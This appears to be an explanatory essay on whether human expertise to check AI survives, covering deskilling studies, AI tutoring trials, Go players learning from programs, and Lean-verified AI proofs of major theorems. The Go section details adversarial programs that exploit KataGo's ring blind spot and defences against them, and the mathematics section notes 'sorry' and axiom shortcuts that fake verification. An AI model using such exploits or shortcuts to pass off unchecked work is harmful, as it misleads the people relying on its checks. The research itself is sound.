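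A clinic could therefore monitor its doctors as a group by switching the AI off on random days, as the Polish clinics did, though patients on those days would lose any benefit from it. It could test individual doctors using fewer cases by showing them recorded videos in which the adenomas are already known, but doctors who realise they are being tested may search more carefully than usual.

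## Learning a skill while AI does the work

Even if endoscopists and other experts keep all their skill, a profession can run short of people able to check AI, because its current experts will retire and their successors may never develop that skill.

Suppose 900 engineers review AI-written code. Each works for 30 years, so 30 retire every year and 30 beginners replace them. The present engineers catch half of the errors. The beginners, who learned while AI did most of the work, catch a quarter. The average engineer then catches 49% of errors after one year, 42% after ten and 25% after thirty. Nobody in this invented example has lost a skill, so researchers who tested the same engineers every year would find no decline. By the time the problem was obvious, many of the people who could have taught the beginners would have retired.

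Few organisations collect data that would show whether people still learn a skill when AI does the work. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that usage records show which tasks people bring to AI and what it produces, but not whether they can do more on their own afterwards. Experiments measure this better, but only in narrow groups and settings. Fan claims only that existing measurements can't settle whether AI has damaged learning across society. When technologies have made people's skills obsolete, people have usually recovered by learning new ones, so a technology that interfered with learning would be harder to recover from.

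### Fifty-two developers and an unfamiliar library

Programmers often learn a library, a package of ready-made code, while using it for a job they have to finish. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recreated this with 52 developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. All of them could search the web, and a random half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

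Developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average than those who had not, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly larger gap. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. However, four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did.

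The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether a person can find what is wrong with code. Anyone who reviews AI-written code needs this skill. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned it by making mistakes. Those developers typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors involved Trio's own concepts.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the developers' screens and sorted those with AI by how they used it.

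| How they used the AI | Developers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
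| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Half of these developers scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. But the groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or skilled to begin with, so telling everyone to ask such questions might help less than one would expect from the table.

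The quiz came right after the tasks. The developers earned a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could, so they had less reason to learn Trio than an employee who will need it again next month. On the other hand, the assistant could only chat, so people had to type questions and read the replies. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use agents, which need less human participation.

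The researchers also found it hard to stop people from using AI. In an early pilot, 35% of the developers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in a second pilot with stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to a different recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings. An employer who tests unassisted performance remotely could easily end up measuring how well people perform with AI.

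### After the AI is switched off

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Participants practised on fraction problems or reading questions, some with the model GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The assistant already had the solutions to the fraction problems, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone.

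| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but participants who were bad at fractions could meet that cutoff by copying from the AI. In the second experiment, the researchers instead excluded people based on a short test that everyone took first, without help. The gap in correct answers fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

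The researchers stress that people gave up more readily after using AI. But skipped problems explain at most about half of the gap in correct answers in each experiment, even if everyone who skipped a problem would otherwise have got it right, and wrong answers make up the rest. Adults don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the AI group more likely did worse because they had practised less or were making less effort. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, so they had little reason to try hard. They also took the test immediately, so the effect may wear off within hours.

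In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group, which never had AI. This resembles what Shen and Tamkin found and has the same weakness. People who had AI but ignored it solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group, although both groups practised without help. The groups must therefore have differed in more than how they used AI, even though they scored similarly on the first short test.

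### A plain chatbot and one that tutors

Teachers can choose which chatbot to provide more easily than they can choose how students use it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of a chatbot in a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students. According to PsyPost, the trial took place in about fifty classes at a Turkish school in autumn 2023 and covered four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a program much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with a version instructed to guide students instead of doing the work for them.

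Students with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice, and those with the tutoring version did 127% better. When the researchers took the AI away, the plain-chatbot group did 17% worse than students who had never had it. The tutoring version largely prevented this loss, which is useful but modest given that its students had done more than twice as well as the control group in practice. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both AI groups were well ahead.

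Students may be losing practice in the same way outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, and found that students spent less time on maths problems and learned less from them. The study compared problems that AI could answer more or less easily, and work done with and without supervision. It did not randomly assign students to use AI, so it is weaker evidence of cause than Bastani and colleagues' trial, but it covers a much longer period.

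### Why the tutoring trials disagree

Later trials of AI tutors in ordinary teaching had very different results. Their effects are given in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out students' scores are. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

| Where | Who directed the use of AI | What the researchers measured | Effect |
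|---|---|---|---|
| 12 schools in Sierra Leone | Teachers, in lessons they planned | Maths test from an outside firm | +0.26 |
| 18 schools in Tennessee | Students, during remedial sessions | The district's maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| One US university | Students with access to a tutor in their course | Course grades | −0.37 |
| 19 universities | Instructors, who designed the AI tools | Mostly supervised paper exams | +0.32 |

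Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone that enrolled 1,763 students in 48 classes. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classes used Google's Gemini in about half of their maths lessons. In those lessons, the teacher set the goals, students worked in pairs with the AI, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2%. Ghahramani's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026) reports that requests for solutions fell from 25% of students' questions in the first week to 10% in the last.

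Google was testing its own product, but it registered its plan in advance and paid an outside firm to write and run the tests. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,637 students at the final test. The effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Stronger students gained more. The reported trend implies a gain of about 0.45 for a student who started one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 for a student who started one below.

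*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed struggling students in Tennessee for two years. Some grades in each school used Khan Academy, an online practice programme, with an AI tutor called Khanmigo that withholds answers. Students in those grades made small gains, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all of them tried the tutor, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way."

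The trial with the worst result involved 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues compared sections of the same course with and without an AI tutor. In the sections with the tutor, grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower and activity on the course website was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, though this estimate was less certain. Losses were larger among students whose parents had not been to university.

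Students may have turned to the tutor instead of the readings and exercises that used to teach them. But course grades can also include homework and participation. If instructors gave marks for activity on the website, grades could fall even if students knew just as much. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) avoids this problem by using exams on which students could not use AI. It reports a gain of 0.32, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. So AI doesn't always harm university students' learning, and the gain may be partly because instructors helped design the tools.

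In the Turkish school, it clearly mattered whether the AI gave answers. That can't explain why results were better in Sierra Leone than in Tennessee, since both tutors were designed not to give answers. The bigger difference is that teachers in Sierra Leone built lessons around the AI, while students in Tennessee had to decide to ask it for help. The alternatives to the AI also differed, since qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, whereas many of the Tennessee control classes were using other maths software.

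Restricting students' use of AI can also backfire. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students prepare for an exam with rewards for good performance. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it freely did better than those who had to read by themselves first. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones. People who want to learn can evidently learn a lot from AI, but a future checker who only wants to finish the day's work is more like Shen and Tamkin's developers.

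### Confidence in checking is not skill at checking

All these trials lasted two years at most, and many lasted less than a day. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) followed people's use of AI over six months, surveying students and staff at a German technical institute three times, with 21, 36 and 23 participants respectively. It found that people can easily get an answer but struggle to confirm it, which it calls a "verification bottleneck".

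By the third wave, 96% of participants were using AI every day, up from 52%. Participants also answered four maths problems of increasing difficulty. Accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest to 48% on the hardest, which asked for the best solution under several constraints. On that problem, the share who believed their answer was correct was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who were right, and about 14 points higher than the share who thought they could prove it.

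This is weak evidence that anyone got worse at checking. The participants were volunteers, and some dropped out while others joined, so a change between waves may only reflect who replied. The study had no group without AI, and the researchers ran no significance tests. They also asked only respondents who had used ChatGPT whether they believed the answer and could prove it, but marked answers from respondents in general, so the two figures behind the 35-point gap may come from somewhat different groups of people.

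Even a large study of this kind would measure confidence, which can move in the opposite direction from skill. Someone who has just learned how often AI makes subtle mistakes may feel less able to verify its answers but catch more of the mistakes. A better test would plant known errors, as Gan and Gan recommend, and be repeated over several years with new problems. The researchers call their work exploratory and say that it can't establish causes.

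### Where senior judgment comes from

Most experts developed their judgment partly by doing routine work early in their careers. A junior accountant prepares reports that a senior one corrects, and a junior programmer learns how a large system works by fixing small faults in it. Employers needed this work done anyway, so the training cost them almost nothing extra. If AI can do the work faster, an employer has to pay for practice whose output it doesn't need, and a competitor may then hire the trained employee.

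Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, expect experts to do less of the work themselves and spend more time directing and judging what AI produces. They warn that the same AI may remove the junior jobs in which people learned to judge such work. Matt Beane, who studies technology and work, says in *The AI Deskilling Paradox* (Communications of the ACM) that AI lets senior engineers work faster, but their younger colleagues can lose the chance to learn beside them.

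The evidence on how AI affects jobs is still thin. Rousse and Scapini cite analyses from 2025 suggesting that AI could disrupt much white-collar work, especially at entry level, but they call the data "somewhat cloudy". A job's exposure to AI also doesn't show that an employer has cut it. Other findings give some reason to expect AI to create opportunities instead. In several experiments that Shen and Tamkin review, AI raised the output of less experienced workers the most, which could make beginners more attractive to hire. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, 37% described doing work that had been beyond their reach, and 12% described new work building and directing AI agents. But these developers already had jobs, and they were judging their own progress.

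Employment figures alone couldn't show whether juniors are learning the skill. A company might keep all its juniors and have them pass on AI output they don't understand, or hire half as many and train them well. It is also unclear how much of the traditional training people will need to check AI's work. Memorising the exact spelling of a command probably matters little, and when working without AI, the trainee endoscopists in Krakow who had learned with it did at least as well as those who hadn't. Debugging is harder to give up, because a reviewer who can't find a fault in code has to trust whoever wrote it.

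Rousse and Scapini propose apprenticeships in which beginners use AI under a human mentor, so that it helps them build judgment instead of replacing it. Employers would still need to check whether this was working, because two programmers can produce equally good work with AI when only one has learned the skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, suggests that tests without AI can help. Its data fit the idea that supervised contests which ban AI let in people who use it to support their practice and keep out those who use it instead of practising. But Yao did not assign the programmers to either way of practising.

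*What's Old Is New* (2026) describes a university probability course in which one group of students handed in homework for marks as usual, while the other earned those marks by explaining their work in small-group tutorials. Both groups took the same exams, and the tutorial group learned more. Some of the gain may have come from spending more time on the subject, because students in the ordinary course could skip their weekly sections. An employer could copy the method by having juniors explain an AI's work to a senior colleague before it goes out, but that would take up time that AI was supposed to save.

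## Go players after programs surpassed them

Professional Go players are the best evidence that experts can learn from something much better than themselves without losing their own skill. Since 2017 they have studied with programs stronger than any human, and they seem to play better without help than professionals did before then.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A stone stays where it was placed unless the opponent surrounds and captures it. The player who encloses more of the board wins.

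In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successors are stronger. Beheim (2025) reports in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* that no human has achieved a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By these ratings, even a player rated 3,900 would be expected to beat AlphaGo Zero only about once in 1,600 games.

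Professionals practice against programs like these and use them to review finished games. The program estimates each player's chance of winning and suggests a next move. A player who prefers a different move can enter it, see how the estimate changes and play on to find out why. The program doesn't explain its suggestions in words, so the player has to work out the reasons for them.

### Better moves after AlphaGo

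Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used the program KataGo to estimate a player's chance of winning after the player's own move and after the move KataGo would have made. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance and the player's gives 49%, the loss is three percentage points, and a smaller loss means a better move. They counted a move as novel if it led to a sequence that no earlier recorded game contained.

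Players began making significantly better moves after programs overtook them. They also played novel moves more often, and those moves became associated with higher quality. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to give up traditional strategies and explore.

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) found a similar rise in a study of 749,190 moves. They report that players made fewer and smaller errors once a strong program was publicly available, and that young players improved most. According to *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), the quality of play in that study was fairly stable until early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years.

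Bilalić and his co-authors also describe a natural experiment that helps show the programs caused the improvement. Korean players in the army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Military service may have left the soldiers less time to practise, so access was probably not the only difference between the groups.

### Did players just memorise the program's moves?

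Lee Sedol retired three years after losing to AlphaGo. In Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026), he says he learned Go as an art, and that it stops being one if you copy moves "from an answer key". The same article reports that over a third of top players' moves match what AI recommends, and that many players say the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to its suggestions. But a matching move doesn't prove that the player copied it, since strong players often find the same good move independently.

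Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation could explain the improvement. They found that players' moves got better even when they differed from the program's preferred move. This is good evidence that the players had learned something more general, though not conclusive, because a player can also memorise a program's second or third choice.

Choi and colleagues found the largest gains early in the game, where memorised moves would help most. The outcome is also most uncertain at that stage, so players may have had more to learn there. Players can't prepare for most of what comes later, because there are far too many possible games.

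Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, provide some evidence about those later stages. They counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points by KataGo's estimate, and looked only at positions either player could still win. Recent professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves. Their error rate rose to between 5% and 10% mid-game and to nearly 15% by about move 180, perhaps because of fatigue and time pressure as well as harder positions. These rates fit the idea that preparation helps most in the opening, but they don't show whether later play has improved without the same figures for professionals before 2016.

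The main finding of Cerioli and colleagues is that professionals now leave more of the board unsettled. Their measure of "strategic tension" is high when many groups of stones and disputed areas depend on one another, so that one move can affect several of them. Tension was higher after 2016 than before, which they interpret as players learning from AI to handle more complicated positions.

It is unclear how much this reflects an increase in skill, because beginners' games have the highest tension of any human games. Tension in professionals' games began rising around 2008, eight years before a program beat a top player. Programs were already improving in 2008, but players may have been changing their style for other reasons.

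### Scoring players by the program they study

Most of this evidence is weakened by its reliance on KataGo or a similar program to rate moves, because a player who adopts one of the program's errors gets a higher score. Cerioli and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements of stones can systematically mislead programs like KataGo.

One reason to trust the scores in ordinary games is that winners' moves scored slightly better than losers' moves in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier paper by Shin's team. Researchers could get stronger evidence, without using a program to score moves, by checking whether players who had access to the programs began winning more of their games against players who didn't.

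Cerioli and colleagues also compared KataGo with another program, Leela Zero, and found that the two programs' predictions of who would end up controlling each part of the board broadly matched. This is weaker support than it seems, because both programs learned by playing against themselves and share a weakness that attackers have since exploited to beat them.

### The same openings everywhere

Go players now play more alike as well as better. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined the first eight moves of the standard sequences played in the corners of the board. For about 15 years, the four most popular sequences had made up 8% to 13% of those played. After a strong program became public in February 2017, their share rose to as much as 37%. One sequence that professionals had almost never played reached 18.7%.

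The best players converged most on the same sequences. In 2021, the ten most popular sequences made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think that stronger players understand the program's suggestions better and know how to continue after them. If so, the convergence partly reflects skill, but it also means that a mistaken evaluation of one popular sequence could affect most of the best players at once.

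Beheim analyzes 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and finds that AI changed openings only modestly and briefly. He mainly looked at each player's first move, which may stay the same while the sequences that follow become more uniform. By his measure, variety was lowest in 2012, before AlphaGo, and increased somewhat when the new programs arrived. He links the earlier decline to players forming a few large communities in place of many small ones.

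Go players also deferred to authority before they had strong programs. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticised a popular eighth move that had a respectable record of wins. According to Beheim, the move vanished from professional play soon afterwards. A player today could check a judgment like his against a program within minutes, so AI has made it easier to challenge famous players, even if it has made players more dependent on programs.

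### Why the players kept their skill

Tournament organisers ban Go players from consulting programs during a game and penalise those they catch. A professional who has memorised 50 moves without understanding them is in trouble if the opponent plays something unexpected on move 51. Every tournament therefore tests Go players without the program, whereas the Turkish students who practised with a plain chatbot discovered how little they had learned only when researchers took it away.

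A player knows the result of a game within hours or days, and can then review the game with the program to find where it went wrong. Prize money gives players a reason to review carefully, and the leading players earn more than $100,000 a year. Players also seem to use the time they save well. Choi and colleagues found that they now spend less time on the standard corner sequences and more on the later stages of the game, where preparation with a program helps little.

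We cannot be sure that these conditions protected the players' skill, because almost all professionals play under them, leaving no comparable group without them. The explanation is still plausible, and it suggests why the result may not carry over to other professions. Unaided games survive because people want to see humans compete, but an accounting firm's clients have no such interest in having a person calculate depreciation. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* notes that games are still a rare example of machines' discoveries changing how people solve problems.

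### The weakness nobody had noticed

KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals used it to judge their moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) showed that it could be badly wrong about a whole class of positions. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program needed about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games when KataGo was playing at a superhuman level.

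The attacking program was bad at Go, and amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. More computing time per move helped but didn't solve the problem. Even when KataGo considered 10 million continuations before each move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

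One of the researchers, a strong amateur, studied the attacker's games and learned the method. Playing online without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked version of KataGo. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people later used the method to beat several other leading programs.

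As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Professionals were probably skilled enough to understand it, since an amateur could learn it from game records, but they had little reason to look for it. They needed to beat other humans, who would not fall for the trick, and they used KataGo to find their own mistakes. The positions that exposed the weakness were also unlikely to come up in a sensible game. Professionals had no duty to search for flaws in KataGo, just as the anatomists who knew of a few of Galen's errors had no duty to search for more.

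Asking another program might not have helped either. The original attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that were normally far stronger than it was.

### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began including positions with these rings in its training, and the original attack soon stopped working. But *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that new attackers could be trained to beat the repaired program. The researchers also tried two defences of their own. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns improving over nine rounds, and in the other, they built a new Go program with a different type of neural network.

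| Defence | Games won by the original attacker | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions with rings | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent at most | 42% |
| A different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

The new attackers achieved these results against programs that considered 65,536 continuations before each move. They still relied on capturing rings, though the rings varied in size or in the stones inside them. A different attacker found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, but that method worked less well when KataGo searched for longer.

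The defences did make the programs harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against a known attack took little computing power, and they think training against enough different attacks might eventually work. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them in the nine-round experiment. The researchers suspect the weakness comes from training a program only against itself, because it then rarely meets an opponent that plays very differently.

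### Playing better and checking the program

The variations on the attack look much alike to a human, and an amateur can easily learn to defend against all of them. Because people and the program make different mistakes, people can be a useful check on it even though it would beat them in almost every normal game. This advantage would shrink if players came to judge positions as the program does, including those it gets wrong.

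None of the studies of professional play measured players' ability to judge a position independently of the program. Tournament results measure how well someone plays against other humans, and KataGo's scores measure how close a player's moves come to KataGo's own standard. A professional could improve on both while becoming less likely to question the program's evaluation of an unusual position.

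The attackers' games would provide many known KataGo errors for testing how well players can check the program. Anyone who knows the rules can also prove that KataGo's verdict was wrong by counting the score once the ring is captured.

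## Mathematics when machines write and check the proofs

Mathematicians now have a program that can confirm every step of a proof, whoever wrote the proof and even if nobody understands the argument as a whole. In November 2026 they used it to accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, the day after the proof was released.

### Provers and sceptics

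A published proof leaves out many small steps, and a journal referee has to fill them in or ask the author to. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, describes checking as a dialogue, an idea he takes from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes. A prover wants to establish a claim, and a sceptic refuses to believe it until the argument compels her to. The sceptic may be a referee, a colleague at a seminar or an imagined reader whose objections the prover tries to anticipate.

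The dialogue catches mistakes and also trains people. Friedman's teachers routinely made him defend his claims, though he thinks they seldom doubted them. But the dialogue takes time, and a reader who trusts the author, or is tired after 200 pages, may accept a step that doesn't follow.

### What Lean's kernel does

Lean is a programming language in which people can write definitions, theorems and proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even gives an idea of what this involves:

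1. By definition, a number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k.
2. Take two even numbers and write them as k + k and m + m.
3. Their sum is (k + k) + (m + m).
4. Rearranged, that is (k + m) + (k + m).
5. So the sum is also a whole number added to itself, as the definition requires.

A mathematician would accept step 4 at a glance, but in Lean it must be derived from earlier theorems about the order and grouping of sums, which are themselves derived from the definition of addition. The writer can use another program or an AI to search for these small steps, but the result must be a complete proof in Lean's basic language. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows a fixed set of rules, regardless of who or what wrote the proof.

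A new proof in Lean can build on anything in its shared library, Mathlib, which according to Hales holds nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors. Translating proofs into a form computers can check used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that AI had written in 11 days.

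### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function takes complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the hypothesis, if true, gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

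On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. At 50 lines a page, that is 340,000 pages, which would take more than nine years to read at 100 pages a day. Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics it uses.

The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof was correct. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version about 76,000 lines long, or roughly 1,500 pages. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it passed all his checks a day later.

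### What people still had to judge

The kernel can check that a proof follows the rules, but people have to decide whether it proves the right statement. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example of a wrong statement in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, since the kernel will reject any proof of a false statement.

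A misstatement that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose a library defined the zeta function as the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is greater than 1, which is the only case where the sum has a finite value, and as 1 everywhere else. This function is never zero, so the claim that all its zeros have a real part of 1/2 would be true only because it has none. The kernel would correctly accept a short proof of that claim.

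Mathlib's statement uses the real zeta function. In words, it says that a complex number s has a real part of 1/2 whenever:

- the zeta function is zero at s;
- s is not one of the negative even numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on;
- s is not 1.

The last condition is a precaution. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this work more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. Experts in number theory and Lean had also vetted the statement. After Alpöge's release, the community put the statement in a separate file and confirmed with two independent tools that his theorem matched it exactly. This ruled out the possibility that any of the 17 million lines had changed the meaning of a term.

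People also had to check the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. An author could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. A forgotten gap has a similar effect. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that writing "sorry" in place of a proof makes Lean treat any goal as finished. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and such shortcuts appear in the list. Rubinstein found only Lean's three standard axioms, which mathematicians use without concern. One is a form of the axiom of choice, and the other two concern when Lean may treat two things as equal.

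The remaining risk was a bug in the kernel, and Buzzard notes that Lean has had one that could let a false proof through. The community therefore ran the proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, points out that the proof could be wrong only if all of them had unnoticed bugs. Independent programs could still share an error if the rules they implement were faulty. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, address this because each has a formal proof, relative to ordinary set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

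Rubinstein ran his checks with Claude Code, which is based on the same family of AI that had helped write the proof. That would be worrying if everyone had relied on his report, but he published his scripts, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT and others ran their own checks.

Lack of computing power can limit this independence. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Rubinstein, by contrast, used his university's own servers for the Riemann hypothesis.

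Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He is right that a mathematician who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because of the certificate has deferred, since she has not worked through the reasons. But she has deferred to public checkers, and doesn't need to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic about any step.

A proof written without AI on the same problem went through a very different process. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo on the day of Alpöge's release. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the draft. Roughly eight hours after posting it, Vakil wrote that he had heard from several readers who had used AI models to look for mistakes and had found apparent problems. Experts now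 have to work out whether the problems are real and whether Masullo can fix them.

### When "checked in Lean" means less

A Lean certificate covers only the theorem stated in the code, which may not be the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-generated mathematics, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 results with code, and in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw Lean files next to a paper could easily assume that they covered its main theorem.

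The written proof and the formal one can also differ. Torres summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the formal proof in Lean. The argument people read can contain a mistake even when the theorem is true and its Lean proof is valid.

### The enormous theorem

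Well before AI wrote any proofs, mathematicians were relying on some that were too long for one person to check. The best-known example is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification is the theorem that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

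According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete. As 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) recounts, others then found parts missing, and closing one crucial gap took until 2004 and another 1,221 pages.

Few people ever knew the whole argument, and by then many of them were near retirement. Richard Lyons, Ronald Solomon and a small group of colleagues have spent decades writing a shorter, more unified proof in a series of books, so that younger mathematicians can learn it without help from the original authors.

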